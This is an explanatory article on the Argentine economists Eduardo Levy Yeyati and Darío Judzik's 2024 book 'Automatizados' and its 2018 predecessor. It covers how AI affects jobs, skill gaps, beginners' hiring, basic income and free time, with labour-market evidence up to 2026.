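# "Automatizados", Eduardo Levy Yeyati and Darío Judzik's book on life and work with AI

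## The two authors and the 2018 book "Después del trabajo"

*Automatizados. Vida y trabajo en tiempos de inteligencia artificial* ("Automated: Life and Work in ...") is a book by two Argentine economists, Eduardo Levy Yeyati and Darío Judzik, on what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to jobs, incomes and free time. The 256-page book came out on 1 May 2024, according to Editorial Planeta's press sheet for *Automatizados* (2024). Its main claim is that "the end of work, as we know it, is possible and probable", which is also the title of La Voz de San Justo's 2024 interview with Levy Yeyati, *El fin del trabajo, tal como lo conocemos, es posible y probable*. Levy Yeyati and Judzik write that the end of work may free people if certain conditions hold, and that there is "room for optimism because there is room for action". Levy Yeyati had already written about some of these questions in *Después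 del trabajo* ("After Work"), a 2018 book about employment in Argentina.

### The authors

Levy Yeyati came to the subject from finance. He trained as a civil engineer in Buenos Aires and took a doctorate in economics at the University of Pennsylvania, according to his curriculum vitae at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. In 2002, just after the collapse of the currency board that had tied the peso to the dollar, he was chief economist of Argentina's central bank. He later ran emerging-markets strategy at Barclays Capital, and in 2016 and 2017 he led the team that drafted President Mauricio Macri's four-year plan, the basis for Macri's proposals on labour and social security reform. From 2017 to 2023 he was founding dean of the School of Government at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella, in Buenos Aires, where he is still a professor. He is also a principal researcher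 at CONICET, Argentina's national research council, and has been at Brookings since 2024. Most of the 54 refereed papers on his curriculum vitae deal with exchange rates, banks and debt, and one deals with employment policy. He said in El Cronista's *El riesgo de quedar en offside laboral frente a la IA* that his interest in technology grew out of studying work, because much of what he saw happening to jobs had to do with technological change, and that he gradually went deeper into the subject. He has also published three novels.

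Judzik is the labour economist of the pair. He has a doctorate in applied economics from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, and his early papers, listed on EconPapers's *Details about Dario Judzik*, concern labour demand, or how much labour firms want to hire at a given wage. One from 2014 compares the United States, Germany and Sweden. Before *Automatizados*, he worked with Levy Yeyati and Martín Montané on an index of labour conflict in Argentina, which IDEAS's *Dario Judzik* dates to 2022. He was executive dean of Di Tella's School of Government when the book came out. According to a 2025 course sheet, Universidad Torcuato Di Tella's *IA y Trabajo*, he also directs a programme on the future of work at the university's Center for Evidence-Based Policies, which Levy Yeyati founded.

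### Jobs, tasks and machines

Both books use a few terms from labour economics. Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks once done by people, and a task is one activity within a job. A domestic worker, for example, washes dishes and clothes, cleans, cooks and perhaps minds a child. The dishwasher and the washing machine took over two of those tasks, yet domestic service survived as an occupation. Levy Yeyati and Luca Sartorio, an economist at Di Tella who also collaborated on *Después del trabajo*, give this example in "Technology and the Future of Work" (Latin America Policy Journal, 2018). Economists call it displacement when a worker loses work to a machine, and complementarity when the machine makes the worker more productive without replacing them.

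The difference between a job and a task matters a good deal for forecasts. Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of jobs in the United States at high risk of automation. Sartorio (2019) points out in *¿Qué sabemos (y qué no sabemos) sobre el futuro del trabajo?* that researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, slightly changed the procedure and arrived at about 9%. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that machines could do every activity in fewer than 5% of occupations, but at least 30% of the activities in six out of ten occupations. Levy Yeyati and Sartorio concluded that nobody could say with reasonable confidence how many jobs in a given occupation would disappear by a given year, but they still found such exercises useful for identifying which workers were more exposed.

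In 2018 it was fairly clear which tasks computers could do well. They were good at routine tasks, whose steps a programmer can write out in full. Such tasks fill the day of factory workers and office clerks in the middle of the pay scale. Computers were bad at the abstract work of managers and professionals (persuading, inventing, solving new problems). They were also bad at manual work that requires adapting to a place or a person, such as cleaning, cooking or caring for the old. People do both kinds of work using knowledge they cannot spell out, so programmers could not turn it into code. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this limit when he wrote, "We can know more than we can tell." By 2024 Levy Yeyati thought that automation had begun to reach sophisticated intellectual work as well.

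The employment figures fitted this account. Economists rank occupations by their wage in a starting year and track each one's share of employment over the following decades. For the United States between 1979 and 2012, the resulting curve is U-shaped because the best-paid and worst-paid occupations gained share while those in the middle lost it. Some economists attributed this to factory and office jobs moving to poorer countries, but most of that apparent effect disappeared once researchers controlled for technology.

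Pay did not follow the same curve, since low-paid services gained jobs without any relative gain in wages. Sartorio gives two reasons. First, technology mostly complemented skilled workers. A petroleum engineer gets better equipment every few years, while a waiter works much as waiters did eighty years ago. Second, a displaced clerk can move into a less skilled job more easily than a more skilled one, so displaced workers crowded into the simpler jobs and held down wages there. Together, these effects widened the skill premium, the extra pay that more skilled workers earn over less skilled ones.

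None of this had lowered the total number of jobs. David Autor and Anna Salomons studied 19 developed economies over four decades and found that when productivity rose in one industry, employment fell there but grew in the others. The more productive industry bought more from its suppliers and sold more cheaply to its customers, and households spent the savings on other things. The net effect on employment was slightly positive. Levy Yeyati and Sartorio accept the finding but ask what would happen if automation reached every sector at once, leaving no other industries to make up for the lost jobs. They leave this question open, and it is the one that matters most for *Automatizados*, whose first hypothesis is that history will not repeat itself and there will be less work.

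They also dispute the common view in the region that technological unemployment is a rich-country problem. Most Latin American workers have low or middling skills and do routine work, so on the American scale almost all of them would fall in the more vulnerable two-thirds. Schools do a poor job of teaching the skills in demand. Independent work, which may mean freelancing in rich countries, is mostly informal work below the minimum wage in Latin America. Two years later, in *Revolución digital y empleo en América Latina*, Levy Yeyati (2020) reviewed the employment, education and income policies available to a region still at an early stage of this technological change.

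### "Después del trabajo"

Sudamericana published *Después del trabajo. El empleo argentino en la cuarta revolución industrial* in May 2018. The book has 352 pages and ten chapters, and it deals with employment in Argentina. The "fourth industrial revolution" of the subtitle is the current wave of digital technology and automation. Carlos Colabello, who teaches economic history at the Universidad Nacional de Cuyo in Mendoza, gives the fullest account of the book's contents in a review of the same title (2019).

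Levy Yeyati begins by asking where automation may lead and whether self-employment will spread, then turns to the Argentine jobs at risk and a dystopia of technological unemployment. The middle of the book covers what the state can do. The book ends with a history of how societies have valued work since the Greeks, a chapter on the next twenty years and an academic annex. He asks whether technology complements or replaces work and whether there will be more jobs or fewer, but the fundamental question for him is the practical one of what Argentines would have to do for that future to depend on them.

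Part of his answer is that the end of a working pattern need not mean the end of an income. According to Maria Valentina Wakeman's (2018) report for the Argentine Council for International Relations, he said at the book's presentation on 23 May 2018 that the eight-hour day was "heading towards extinction", in Argentina as elsewhere. He thought people feared this because they had come to associate losing work with losing income.

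On education he separates the stock of workers, who already have their training, from the flow, who are now entering the formal system. The flow is a problem because many students drop out of secondary school and university and join the supply of less skilled labour. He sees the stock as a harder problem, since he considers retraining a worker of forty possible but rather unlikely. He said at the presentation that school reform cannot help much here, because the workforce of the next twenty-five years consists of people who have already left school. For training he recommends technical and vocational programmes that are "dual", split between a classroom and a firm, and short, because people will probably have to go through several in a working life.

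These two positions are hard to reconcile. If a forty-year-old is unlikely to retrain once, a plan in which everyone retrains several times will work only for people who start young, and the present stock of workers will need some other policy. Colabello agrees with the emphasis on education and a less rigid system, but he would drop the distinction between stock and flow. He argues that as changes come faster, all the stock turns into flow, with retraining becoming a continuous part of the job and the line between classroom and workplace blurring. He even wonders whether students are so mistaken to drop out if they judge that their schools do not prepare them for the world they see. That last point is weak because, by the book's own account, dropouts end up among the least skilled, which completes Levy Yeyati's circle of poverty, poor schooling and unemployment.

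Levy Yeyati's other major complaint is that social protection depends too much on the labour contract. Argentina has a simplified tax regime for small independent workers, the *monotributo*, with modest social security. Private firms and the state itself use it to take on workers who are in effect regular employees, on looser terms. Other self-employed people pay high taxes and contributions and get little more than a small pension contribution in return. Below them, a group that is hard to count but surely large has no formal benefits.

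To find a way out he compares three models:

- In the liberal model of the United States, the state deregulated work without adding social protection. Union membership, already low, fell further and pay became more unequal.
- Germany's dual model kept strong protection and rigid collective bargaining for union members, generally in competitive industries with high value added. Workers in services and less productive industries got deregulation, "mini-jobs" and poorer protection, for which the state pays a larger share.
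- In the Scandinavian model, collective agreements leave pay to talks inside each firm and concentrate on job security, leave and training. Unions, the state and employers jointly finance and run a training fund open to all employees.

He suggests that the Scandinavian model suits Argentina best. Its agreements span sectors and cover women and both skilled and unskilled services, so pay differs less between sectors than in Germany. A fund open to every employee also helps the existing workforce more than school reform does, since workers can draw on it in mid-career.

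The difficulty with a training fund for employees is how many Argentines it would reach. In a later talk to a business audience, reported in El Cronista's *Levy Yeyati en IDEA*, Levy Yeyati said that more than half of the country's workers are informal or independent. He also said the labour market is split in a way that wages alone do not explain. To show this, he asked the employers how many would hire a *piquetero*, a member of the road-blocking protest movements of the unemployed, if it meant paying a lower wage. Only a handful raised their hands. A training fund for employees does not help people whom no one will employ, and the Scandinavian countries did not have to build theirs around so large an informal sector.

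Colabello makes a related criticism. He notes that much of the book's analysis concerns the creation, destruction and protection of dependent employment, in which a worker has an employer. According to a figure he takes from the book, such employment covered 75% of the active population in rich countries in 1975. He asks what happens if that share starts to fall, and doubts that "employer" and "employee" will stay useful categories, since work may come to look more like a relation between someone who provides a service and someone who receives it. He would therefore extend social security to every form of work, and to people who do not work, so that flexibility for firms and cover for workers no longer conflict. Levy Yeyati partly addresses this by devoting a chapter to independent work and criticising benefits tied to a contract. But all three of his models are ways of organising employees,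 which is a real limitation for Argentina.

A universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone whether or not they work, would bypass the contract altogether. Levy Yeyati devotes the seventh chapter to it, asking how it would affect the labour supply and public finances. A person with a guaranteed income may work fewer hours or turn down a bad job. The gross cost is the payment multiplied by the whole population, before subtracting any benefits it replaces. If machines leave too few jobs for everyone, it matters less that some people choose to work less, but the state also collects less tax on wages to fund the scheme. He and Judzik returned to the idea in 2024, taking into account generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code on request).

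The 2018 book ends with cautious hope. Levy Yeyati advises against rushing to conclusions. He thinks a combination of market discipline, business owners' need to sell what they produce and state redistribution will most likely balance growth and distribution. The need to sell presumably matters because even a fully automated firm needs customers with money. Levy Yeyati writes on page 337 that technology is "the door to a better future" and that only the key is missing. Colabello ends his review by remarking that the worker is curiously absent from this search for a solution. The omission is odd because Levy Yeyati's preferred model has unions helping to run the training fund.

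## Which jobs and tasks the 2024 book expects to go, and which to stay

In 2018 Levy Yeyati left open whether machines would end up destroying more work than they create. In *Automatizados* he and Judzik take a side: there will be less work. They build the book around four questions:

- What will technology do to a person's chances of getting a good job?
- If work becomes scarce, what will replace it as the way of distributing income?
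- Is there a "trench" (*trinchera*) of human work that is immune to automation?
- What will people do with their free hours as these pile up?

They also start from four hypotheses, which La Voz de San Justo lists in its interview. The first is that history does not repeat itself and there will be less work. The second is that technology can free people or fragment them. The third is that automation has human limits, and the fourth is that work turns into unpaid work rather than vanishing. The hypotheses answer the questions more or less in order, though the second leaves income fairly open.

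The book has four chapters. "Nada será como antes" ("Nothing Will Be as Before") covers automation and the skills it replaces. "Promedios tramposos" ("Misleading Averages") discusses winners and losers and introduces the Robin Hood effect, the authors' name for AI narrowing the gap between skilled and unskilled workers. "El ocaso del obrero" ("The Twilight of the Labourer") covers the history of the worker and the need to adapt. "El paraíso tan temido" ("The Paradise So Feared") discusses basic income and leisure. An appendix called "Baulera", the Argentine word for a storage room in an apartment building, holds ideas the authors left out of the chapters but did not want to throw away.

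### Educated work is now at risk too

In *Why AI May Be Better for Latin America Than You Think*, a 2024 article for Americas Quarterly, Levy Yeyati recalls that a few years earlier economists largely agreed that automation mainly threatened workers in the middle of the skill range and would widen the skill premium.

He had begun to revise this view while he was still dean at Di Tella. He wrote in Americas Quarterly's *Latin American Cities and the Future of Work* that computers were becoming able to do part of the work of drivers and delivery workers and, "to a lesser extent", of physicians, accountants and programmers. By the time of the book, the authors had dropped that qualification. In a radio interview reported in El Marplatense's *Inteligencia artificial y trabajo*, Judzik said that a couple of years earlier people had thought routine jobs requiring a mid-level education were the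 most threatened. He said AI was now replacing tasks that require a university education, and that nobody was exempt.

The reason is that generative AI gets around the limit Polanyi described. It learns from a vast number of examples of finished work, so nobody has to spell out how a lawyer drafts a contract. Levy Yeyati and Judzik conclude that it can substitute for knowledge, and therefore for the people who spent longest acquiring it. They add that these machines are immaterial and work on symbols, whereas industrial machines replaced physical force and movement.

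Data on where people use AI fit this account. Cafferata's (2026) *Estructura productiva, exposición a la IA y resiliencia laboral*, a set of seminar slides from the Universidad del CEMA in Buenos Aires, gives an index of relative AI use by occupation in the United States. Computing and mathematics score 13.7, business and finance 8.0, and law 7.3. Office and administrative support, the standard example of a job at risk in the earlier consensus, scores only 4.2, and construction and extraction 0.03. In Latin America, too, exposure to AI rises with education, which was not true of older automation.

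How much workers use AI, however, is a poor guide to who will lose their job. A programmer who works with AI all day may be about to be replaced or may simply be getting more done. Although professionals are now at risk too, forecasts still put most of the decline in lower-paid jobs. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, expect more than 70% of declining employment in the United States to be in the bottom two-fifths of the wage scale, mainly in office support, retail and transport. At a seminar summarised in Georgetown Americas Institute's *AI and the Future of Work in Latin America* (2025), Levy Yeyati still spoke of the older worry, a hollowing out of routine, middle-skill jobs in factories, call centres and back offices.

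### Why there would be less work in total

Levy Yeyati and Judzik start their case for a smaller total with history. In their reading, earlier technological revolutions replaced particular skills rather than occupations. When machines took over physical strength, people moved into routine work, and when computers took over routine, people moved into work that required thinking. Generative AI is now taking over much of the thinking. They summarize the sequence on page 33: "The worker who was muscle, then routine, later brain, must be heart." They call this displacement evolutionary rather than cyclical, which presumably means that once a machine takes over a skill, workers do not get it back.

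So far the argument shows only that many present jobs will go, as many did in every earlier wave. To conclude that the total number of jobs will shrink, the authors also need to claim that AI will be able to do the new jobs that appear. Levy Yeyati argued for this at the Georgetown seminar. He said he would expect AI to replace a new job too, unless someone could show him that it would differ from those already replaced, because AI substitutes for "the function of a human worker rather than a particular task".

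If AI makes contracts cheap to draft, small businesses that never used a lawyer might start ordering them. In earlier waves of automation, that extra demand would have meant more work for lawyers, or for some new kind of contract adviser. It creates no jobs if AI can also do the extra drafting and the advising. But if a person still has to check and sign each contract, cheaper drafting could leave more people working in law than before. The effect on jobs depends on whether some part of the work stays with a human, and on how large that part is.

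The standard objection, which Autor and Salomons's findings support, is that new tasks and rising demand have always restored employment. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. Even then, about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to change occupations, and only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. According to *Comentarios sobre "Automatizados"* (2026), an unsigned summary of the book, Levy Yeyati and Judzik also consider the slow pace at which people can convert their skills a bigger problem than the disappearance of jobs.

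Levy Yeyati answers the objection by putting the burden of proof on the other side, which seems too quick. Nobody in 1900 could have described the work of a web designer, so a failure to name the jobs of 2050 is weak evidence that there will be none. But history doesn't settle the question either, because past machines could each do only a few things. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, treats the outcome as open. It describes three possible effects, HR Dive reports: AI may make workers more productive in their current roles, replace tasks and destroy jobs, or create new tasks at which people have an advantage. If replacement dominates, Hiring Lab thinks American unemployment could reach 21.2% in the information sector and 11.8% in finance by 2032.

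"Less work" can also mean either fewer people working or shorter hours. Judzik said on the radio that fewer people would work, and for fewer hours, but more productively. Society could then spread the hours so that everyone keeps a job with shorter hours, or let some people work while others do not. Levy Yeyati later told El Cronista that he would not say any jobs were going to disappear, only that people would work fewer hours and do different tasks. Counting jobs can test the harsher version of the hypothesis, in which fewer people work, but is of little use for testing the milder one, in which people keep their jobs but work less.

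### The employment figures to 2026

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, some 1.5 million fewer than if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The comparison with the earlier trend was made by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

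This is roughly what a reader of Levy Yeyati and Judzik would expect for educated work. It gives less support to their claim about the total number of jobs, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, for a net gain of about 3.7 million. The cause of the gap is also uncertain. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Its size also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would have kept growing as it did before 2020.

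Comparing occupations helps isolate AI's effect. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) examined 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 to see whether those with heavy AI use diverged from the rest after 2023. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in the heavily exposed occupations fell by 6.7%. They suggest that firms are taking the gains from AI through lower pay instead of smaller staffs. If they are right, demand for workers can weaken for some time before the number of jobs falls.

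The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, which SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes. Only about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Roughly 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data for it or checking that a firm's use of it complies with the rules. The 6% figure is direct but modest support for the objection that new tasks appear. However, the survey's job-loss figure misses people whom firms never hired, because they have no lost job to report, and the Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers say that this is how the white-collar jobs went missing.

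The American figures up to late 2026 match the book's account of who is exposed more closely than they match its forecast of less work. The book gives no date for that forecast, so a few years of rising employment cannot refute it.

### The human refuge

If the worker "must be heart", the next question is how much of that work exists. The authors' trench includes two kinds of work that are worth distinguishing: work that machines do badly, and work that buyers want a person to do, however well a machine might do it.

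Judzik lists empathy, moral judgement, emotional intelligence, teamwork, coordination and improvisation among the things machines do badly. He said AI "in its existing state" was still a long way from being good at teaching, nursing, care, cooking and some creative work. On page 33, Levy Yeyati and Judzik similarly expect people's advantage to lie in emotion and empathy "at least for a time". This advantage depends on what machines cannot yet do, and may shrink. Cooks and nurses are also partly protected by cost, since automating physical work often takes robots, which the McKinsey Global Institute notes can be more expensive to deploy than software that does cognitive work.

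Levy Yeyati also sees a role for people in linking the technology to its users. For example, he says "the software developer will survive better than the programmer". AI can do the programmer's job of turning a specification into code, while the developer finds out what the customer needs and decides what to build. Similarly, a doctor will use AI to diagnose better while giving the patient personal attention, so the occupation will keep its name but the work will change.

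Software is the best place to test this, since AI has gone furthest there. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, so the link role is still normal in at least one leading laboratory. We cannot infer from this figure how many people the role will employ. One engineer may steer ten times as many changes as before, and a firm might then need fewer engineers even if a human were involved in every change.

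Creativity is the weakest part of the trench. Judzik said that AI "does not create new things" and makes a sort of collage from its enormous store of data. Levy Yeyati, more carefully, accepted that AI can recombine patterns into something new, but called inspiration and innovation inherently human. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI covered the proof in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was not in any existing paper. It may well combine known methods in a new way, but most proofs by mathematicians do too, so recombining existing ideas would not distinguish AI from people.

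There is better evidence for the narrower claim that, for now, judging which ideas are worth pursuing and which results matter looks safer from automation than originality as such. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. This is compatible with the result on the Riemann hypothesis, which is a precisely stated problem where a computer can check a proposed answer line by line. An open-ended research task is not precisely stated and its results can't be checked that way, so someone has to judge them.

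The other sort of refuge is work that people want done by a human, whatever machines can do. Levy Yeyati borrows from the critic Walter Benjamin, who argued in 1936 that the *Mona Lisa* has an "aura" that a perfect copy lacks. Buyers already pay for a certificate that a painting is authentic, and Levy Yeyati expects them to ask and pay for a "certificate of humanity" showing that a person helped make a good or provide a service. He doubts that people will go to concerts given by machines, just as they resent singers who lip-sync. According to a column in La Nación (2024), viewers may likewise come to long for signs of a human hand in paintings, even if machines can paint.

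The Riemann proof doesn't weaken this argument, because the argument is about taste. Levy Yeyati even thinks the premium for human work may rise as artificial goods spread. But it is unclear how many people could live on that premium. Certified goods would by definition cost more than machine-made ones, so artists and craftsmen would need customers with money to spare. In his view, this demand can grow only if society first solves the problem of income distribution.

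Women now do most of the teaching, therapy, and care of children, adults and the sick that make up much of the work in the trench. Levy Yeyati and Judzik ask whether women are better prepared for these occupations or whether the pattern is a cultural equilibrium that could change once men lose their jobs. Levy Yeyati told La Voz de San Justo that the question is hard to answer with data and that the book leaves it open. If men displaced from offices and factories can move into care, they will compete with the women already there and could hold down wages, as displaced clerks once did when they crowded into simpler jobs. If they cannot or will not move, the trench will protect far fewer of the people who need it.

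### More time for Argentina, and less training

Judzik expected AI to take some years to become widespread in production in Argentina, where everything arrives more slowly, and he saw the delay as a chance for the country to think. But he thought Argentine workers would be more vulnerable when AI did arrive, because they have less training on average. He did not believe that Argentina was using the time. "We are procrastinating quite a lot," he said, and compared it to climate change.

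Others have since come to a similar view of the delay. In 2026, Cafferata concluded from a comparison of countries that "Argentina does not win because it is better; it gains time." Argentina and the United States sit at opposite ends of the exposure scale in that comparison. He warns that his regression does not identify causes and that a proper test needs a larger sample. The McKinsey Global Institute attributes the delay across Latin America to work that is more physical than in the United States and Europe, and to lower wages, which give firms less reason to automate. Low wages may not slow the automation of office work, because software can undercut even a low salary as it gets cheaper. *Comentarios sobre "Automatizados"* makes this point about administration and customer service.

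Judzik's "slower" also needs some qualification. Around 80% of firms in Latin America and the Caribbean already use AI tools, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's article *Will AI Boost Productivity—or Widen Inequality?* (2026). Only 23% report any economic benefit, however, and 6% a significant impact. These figures cover the whole region, not just Argentina, but they suggest that the lag is now less in getting the technology than in reorganising work around it. The bank compares this to electricity, which did little for factories until their owners redesigned production. Such a delay could end quickly in any firm that works out how to reorganise.

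The evidence on training favours Judzik's pessimism. The IDB reports that only about 30% of adults in the region have basic digital skills and three in four students fall short of minimum proficiency in mathematics. Levy Yeyati told El Cronista that more than half of Argentina's informal or independent workers lack the skills that are in demand. He added that nobody had specifically raised training in the labour reform debate then under way.

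## Inequality, income and free time in the 2024 book

In "Promedios tramposos", the second chapter of *Automatizados*, Levy Yeyati and Judzik argue that workers with little training are vulnerable to AI but could also benefit from it most. They call this benefit the Robin Hood effect. An experienced lawyer earns more than a beginner largely because she knows more. Levy Yeyati and Judzik write on page 30 that if AI supplies that knowledge to anyone who asks, it puts the less skilled worker level with the most sophisticated one by "replacing precisely what separates them". This would reverse the effect of computers, which had widened the skill premium for decades.

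The gap can also close because experts earn less. If a beginner with AI can draft a good contract, clients have less reason to pay an expert's rates, and the expert's pay may fall towards the beginner's. Levy Yeyati allowed for this in his El Cronista interview, saying that AI "equalises, perhaps it equalises downwards, but it equalises". A measure of inequality would show the same improvement whether beginners earned more or experts earned less.

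### What the effect does to jobs

In a hypothetical office of four people, two novices handle 10 cases an hour each and two experts handle 20 each, for a total of 60. AI then raises the novices to 20 and does nothing for the experts. The skill gap has closed, but any three of the four can now handle the 60 cases, so one job is lost unless demand rises to 80.

Whether demand rises that far depends on what customers do with the savings. If wages are the office's only cost and the total wage bill stays the same, handling 80 cases instead of 60 cuts the cost per case by a quarter. If the office passes on the whole saving and customers spend the same total as before, they will buy 80 cases and all four people will keep their jobs. If customers have only 60 cases to bring and keep the savings, the office will need three people.

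The arithmetic doesn't determine who leaves. If experts still earn more, the office saves most by letting one go. It can avoid dismissing anyone by waiting until someone resigns and not hiring the next novice. So the Robin Hood effect can help novices who already have a job and hurt those looking for one.

### Residents and visitors

The second idea in the chapter, which is subtitled "Residentes & Visitantes", contrasts with the first. *Comentarios sobre "Automatizados"* describes residents as well integrated into the digital world, well educated and able to keep adapting. Visitors take part in that world only partially or precariously, and automation can easily displace them. In the bad scenario, a few technology companies collect most of the gains while good jobs become scarcer, wages fall and more people are excluded.

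The division into residents and visitors could persist even if AI gives knowledge to everyone, probably because it concerns a different gap from the Robin Hood effect. The Robin Hood effect applies to people who do the same task with the same tool, whereas the division depends on who gets to use the tool and who can move to another task when it takes over the old one. *Comentarios sobre "Automatizados"* gives the example of schools in Latin America, where richer families buy connectivity and good private education, while public schools in poor areas often lack basic infrastructure. AI could then narrow the gap inside each office that uses it while widening the gap between people who work in such offices and people who don't.

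However, education alone does not make someone a resident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research that found demand for online freelancers fell sharply in writing and translation after the release of ChatGPT, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Translators are skilled and already worked online, but they lacked a skill that AI made more valuable.

### Customer-service agents with an AI assistant

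The best-known evidence for the Robin Hood effect comes from *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025). They studied 5,172 agents, most of them from the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company gave some agents an assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The assistant read the conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

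Agents had to take a training session before they could use the assistant, and the company could run only a few sessions a week. People on the same team therefore started in different months, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. This let the researchers compare how each agent's results changed after getting the assistant with the results of agents who did not yet have it. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour.

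That average is misleading in the way the chapter's title suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their earlier speed, success rate and customer ratings. With the assistant, the lowest fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the top fifth showed no significant gain. The best agents resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and got slightly lower ratings, perhaps because following a suggestion took less effort than thinking of something better. Newcomers also learned faster. After two months with the assistant, they did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

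The developers trained the tool on past conversations and gave extra weight to those of top performers, which helps to explain the result. The tool passed on habits that the best agents could not easily have written down, and weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. Agents seem to have kept some of what they learned, because those who had used the assistant for a few months stayed faster than before even when it broke down, although outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

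This is strong evidence that AI can close a skill gap within one job, but weaker evidence for Levy Yeyati's claim to El Cronista that people at the lowest levels of a firm gain much more in productivity than its managers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents with other agents, and an agent who improves does not necessarily become the equal of a manager. They also had no data on pay or on whom the company hired. Managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, so weaker agents may well have earned more, but the company could also have raised its targets.

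A later experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba supports the average gain, and its design was stronger because the company chose at random which customer-service agents got the assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that these agents finished chats sooner and got higher ratings from customers.

AI can have the opposite effect on inequality in other tasks. Roldán Monés (2024), of the Spanish research centre EsadeEcPol, gave randomly chosen students in a debating tournament access to ChatGPT while they prepared for one-to-one debates, and found that AI widened the differences between participants. One plausible reason is that a support agent can paste in a good answer, while a debater has to choose which arguments to use and defend them against an opponent. If so, the Robin Hood effect should be strongest in tasks where AI's output can be used unedited. Employers are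 also most likely to consider replacing people entirely in those tasks.

### Fewer openings for beginners

American payroll data suggest that firms are not hiring more beginners in the occupations most exposed to AI, even if AI makes beginners more productive. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow employment by age and occupation. In the most exposed occupations, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% relative to other occupations, after allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The adjustment came mainly through the number of jobs rather than pay, and it was concentrated where AI does the work instead of assisting the worker.

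The gap has since grown. In an August 2026 revision with data to June, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. They still found no widespread job displacement across the economy. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) breaks the 19% gap into an 11% fall in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations since November 2022 and a 10% rise in the least exposed. About half of it therefore reflects growth in the least exposed occupations rather than job losses in the most exposed ones.

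These results do not contradict the customer-service study, because a firm whose beginners become more productive can still reduce its staff by hiring less, without dismissing anyone. A call centre with 100 agents might lose 60 a year, in line with industry estimates of turnover. If AI raises output per agent by 15% and the number of chats stays the same, the centre needs about 87 agents. It keeps the 40 who stayed and hires 47 instead of 60, a drop of more than a fifth. With the same productivity gain, an accounting firm of 100 that loses only 10 people a year would still have 90 when it needs 87, and would hire nobody that year.

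Firm-level data fit this mechanism. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors rather than because more juniors left.

But a general slowdown in hiring could produce much the same pattern without AI. Everyone in the group aged 22 to 25 ages out within four years, and only new hiring replaces them, so a freeze shrinks this group faster than older ones. The decline also seems to have started too early for ChatGPT to be the cause. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. It also cites researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who found that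 advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell at similar rates. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) suggests remote work as another explanation, since accounting for it considerably weakens the apparent effect of AI in some settings.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have answered part of this. The gap they found remains when they exclude technology firms and control for exposure to interest rates and for whether people can do the job from home. An early start in 2022 also doesn't easily explain why the gap kept widening until mid-2026. More recent vacancies look less even too. *The Capability Transfer* quotes figures from Indeed's Hiring Lab in which entry-level postings in the United States fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose by 14.7%. The hiring slowdown probably started the decline and AI may well have kept it going, but nobody has cleanly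 separated their effects.

Beginners need a first job before AI can make them better at it, which matters for the book's argument. If firms stop offering such jobs, young people with degrees may end up as visitors, even though the Robin Hood effect works as described for everyone who has a job.

### Paying people without wages

Most people get their share of what an economy produces through paid work. If AI reduces paid work, as Levy Yeyati and Judzik forecast, total output may rise while many people can no longer afford any of it. They therefore ask how else income could be distributed.

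In a radio interview reported by El Marplatense, Judzik proposed a universal basic income "financed as part of the profitability" that the new technologies generate. *Comentarios sobre "Automatizados"* attributes a similar plan to the book, in which a more progressive tax system would capture some of the gains that would otherwise stay with technology companies. The payment would guarantee a minimum level of consumption and give people what the summary calls the "option of time", the freedom to work fewer hours without falling into poverty. Levy Yeyati had already examined the idea in 2018, but as one policy among several for a country where there was still plenty of work to do.

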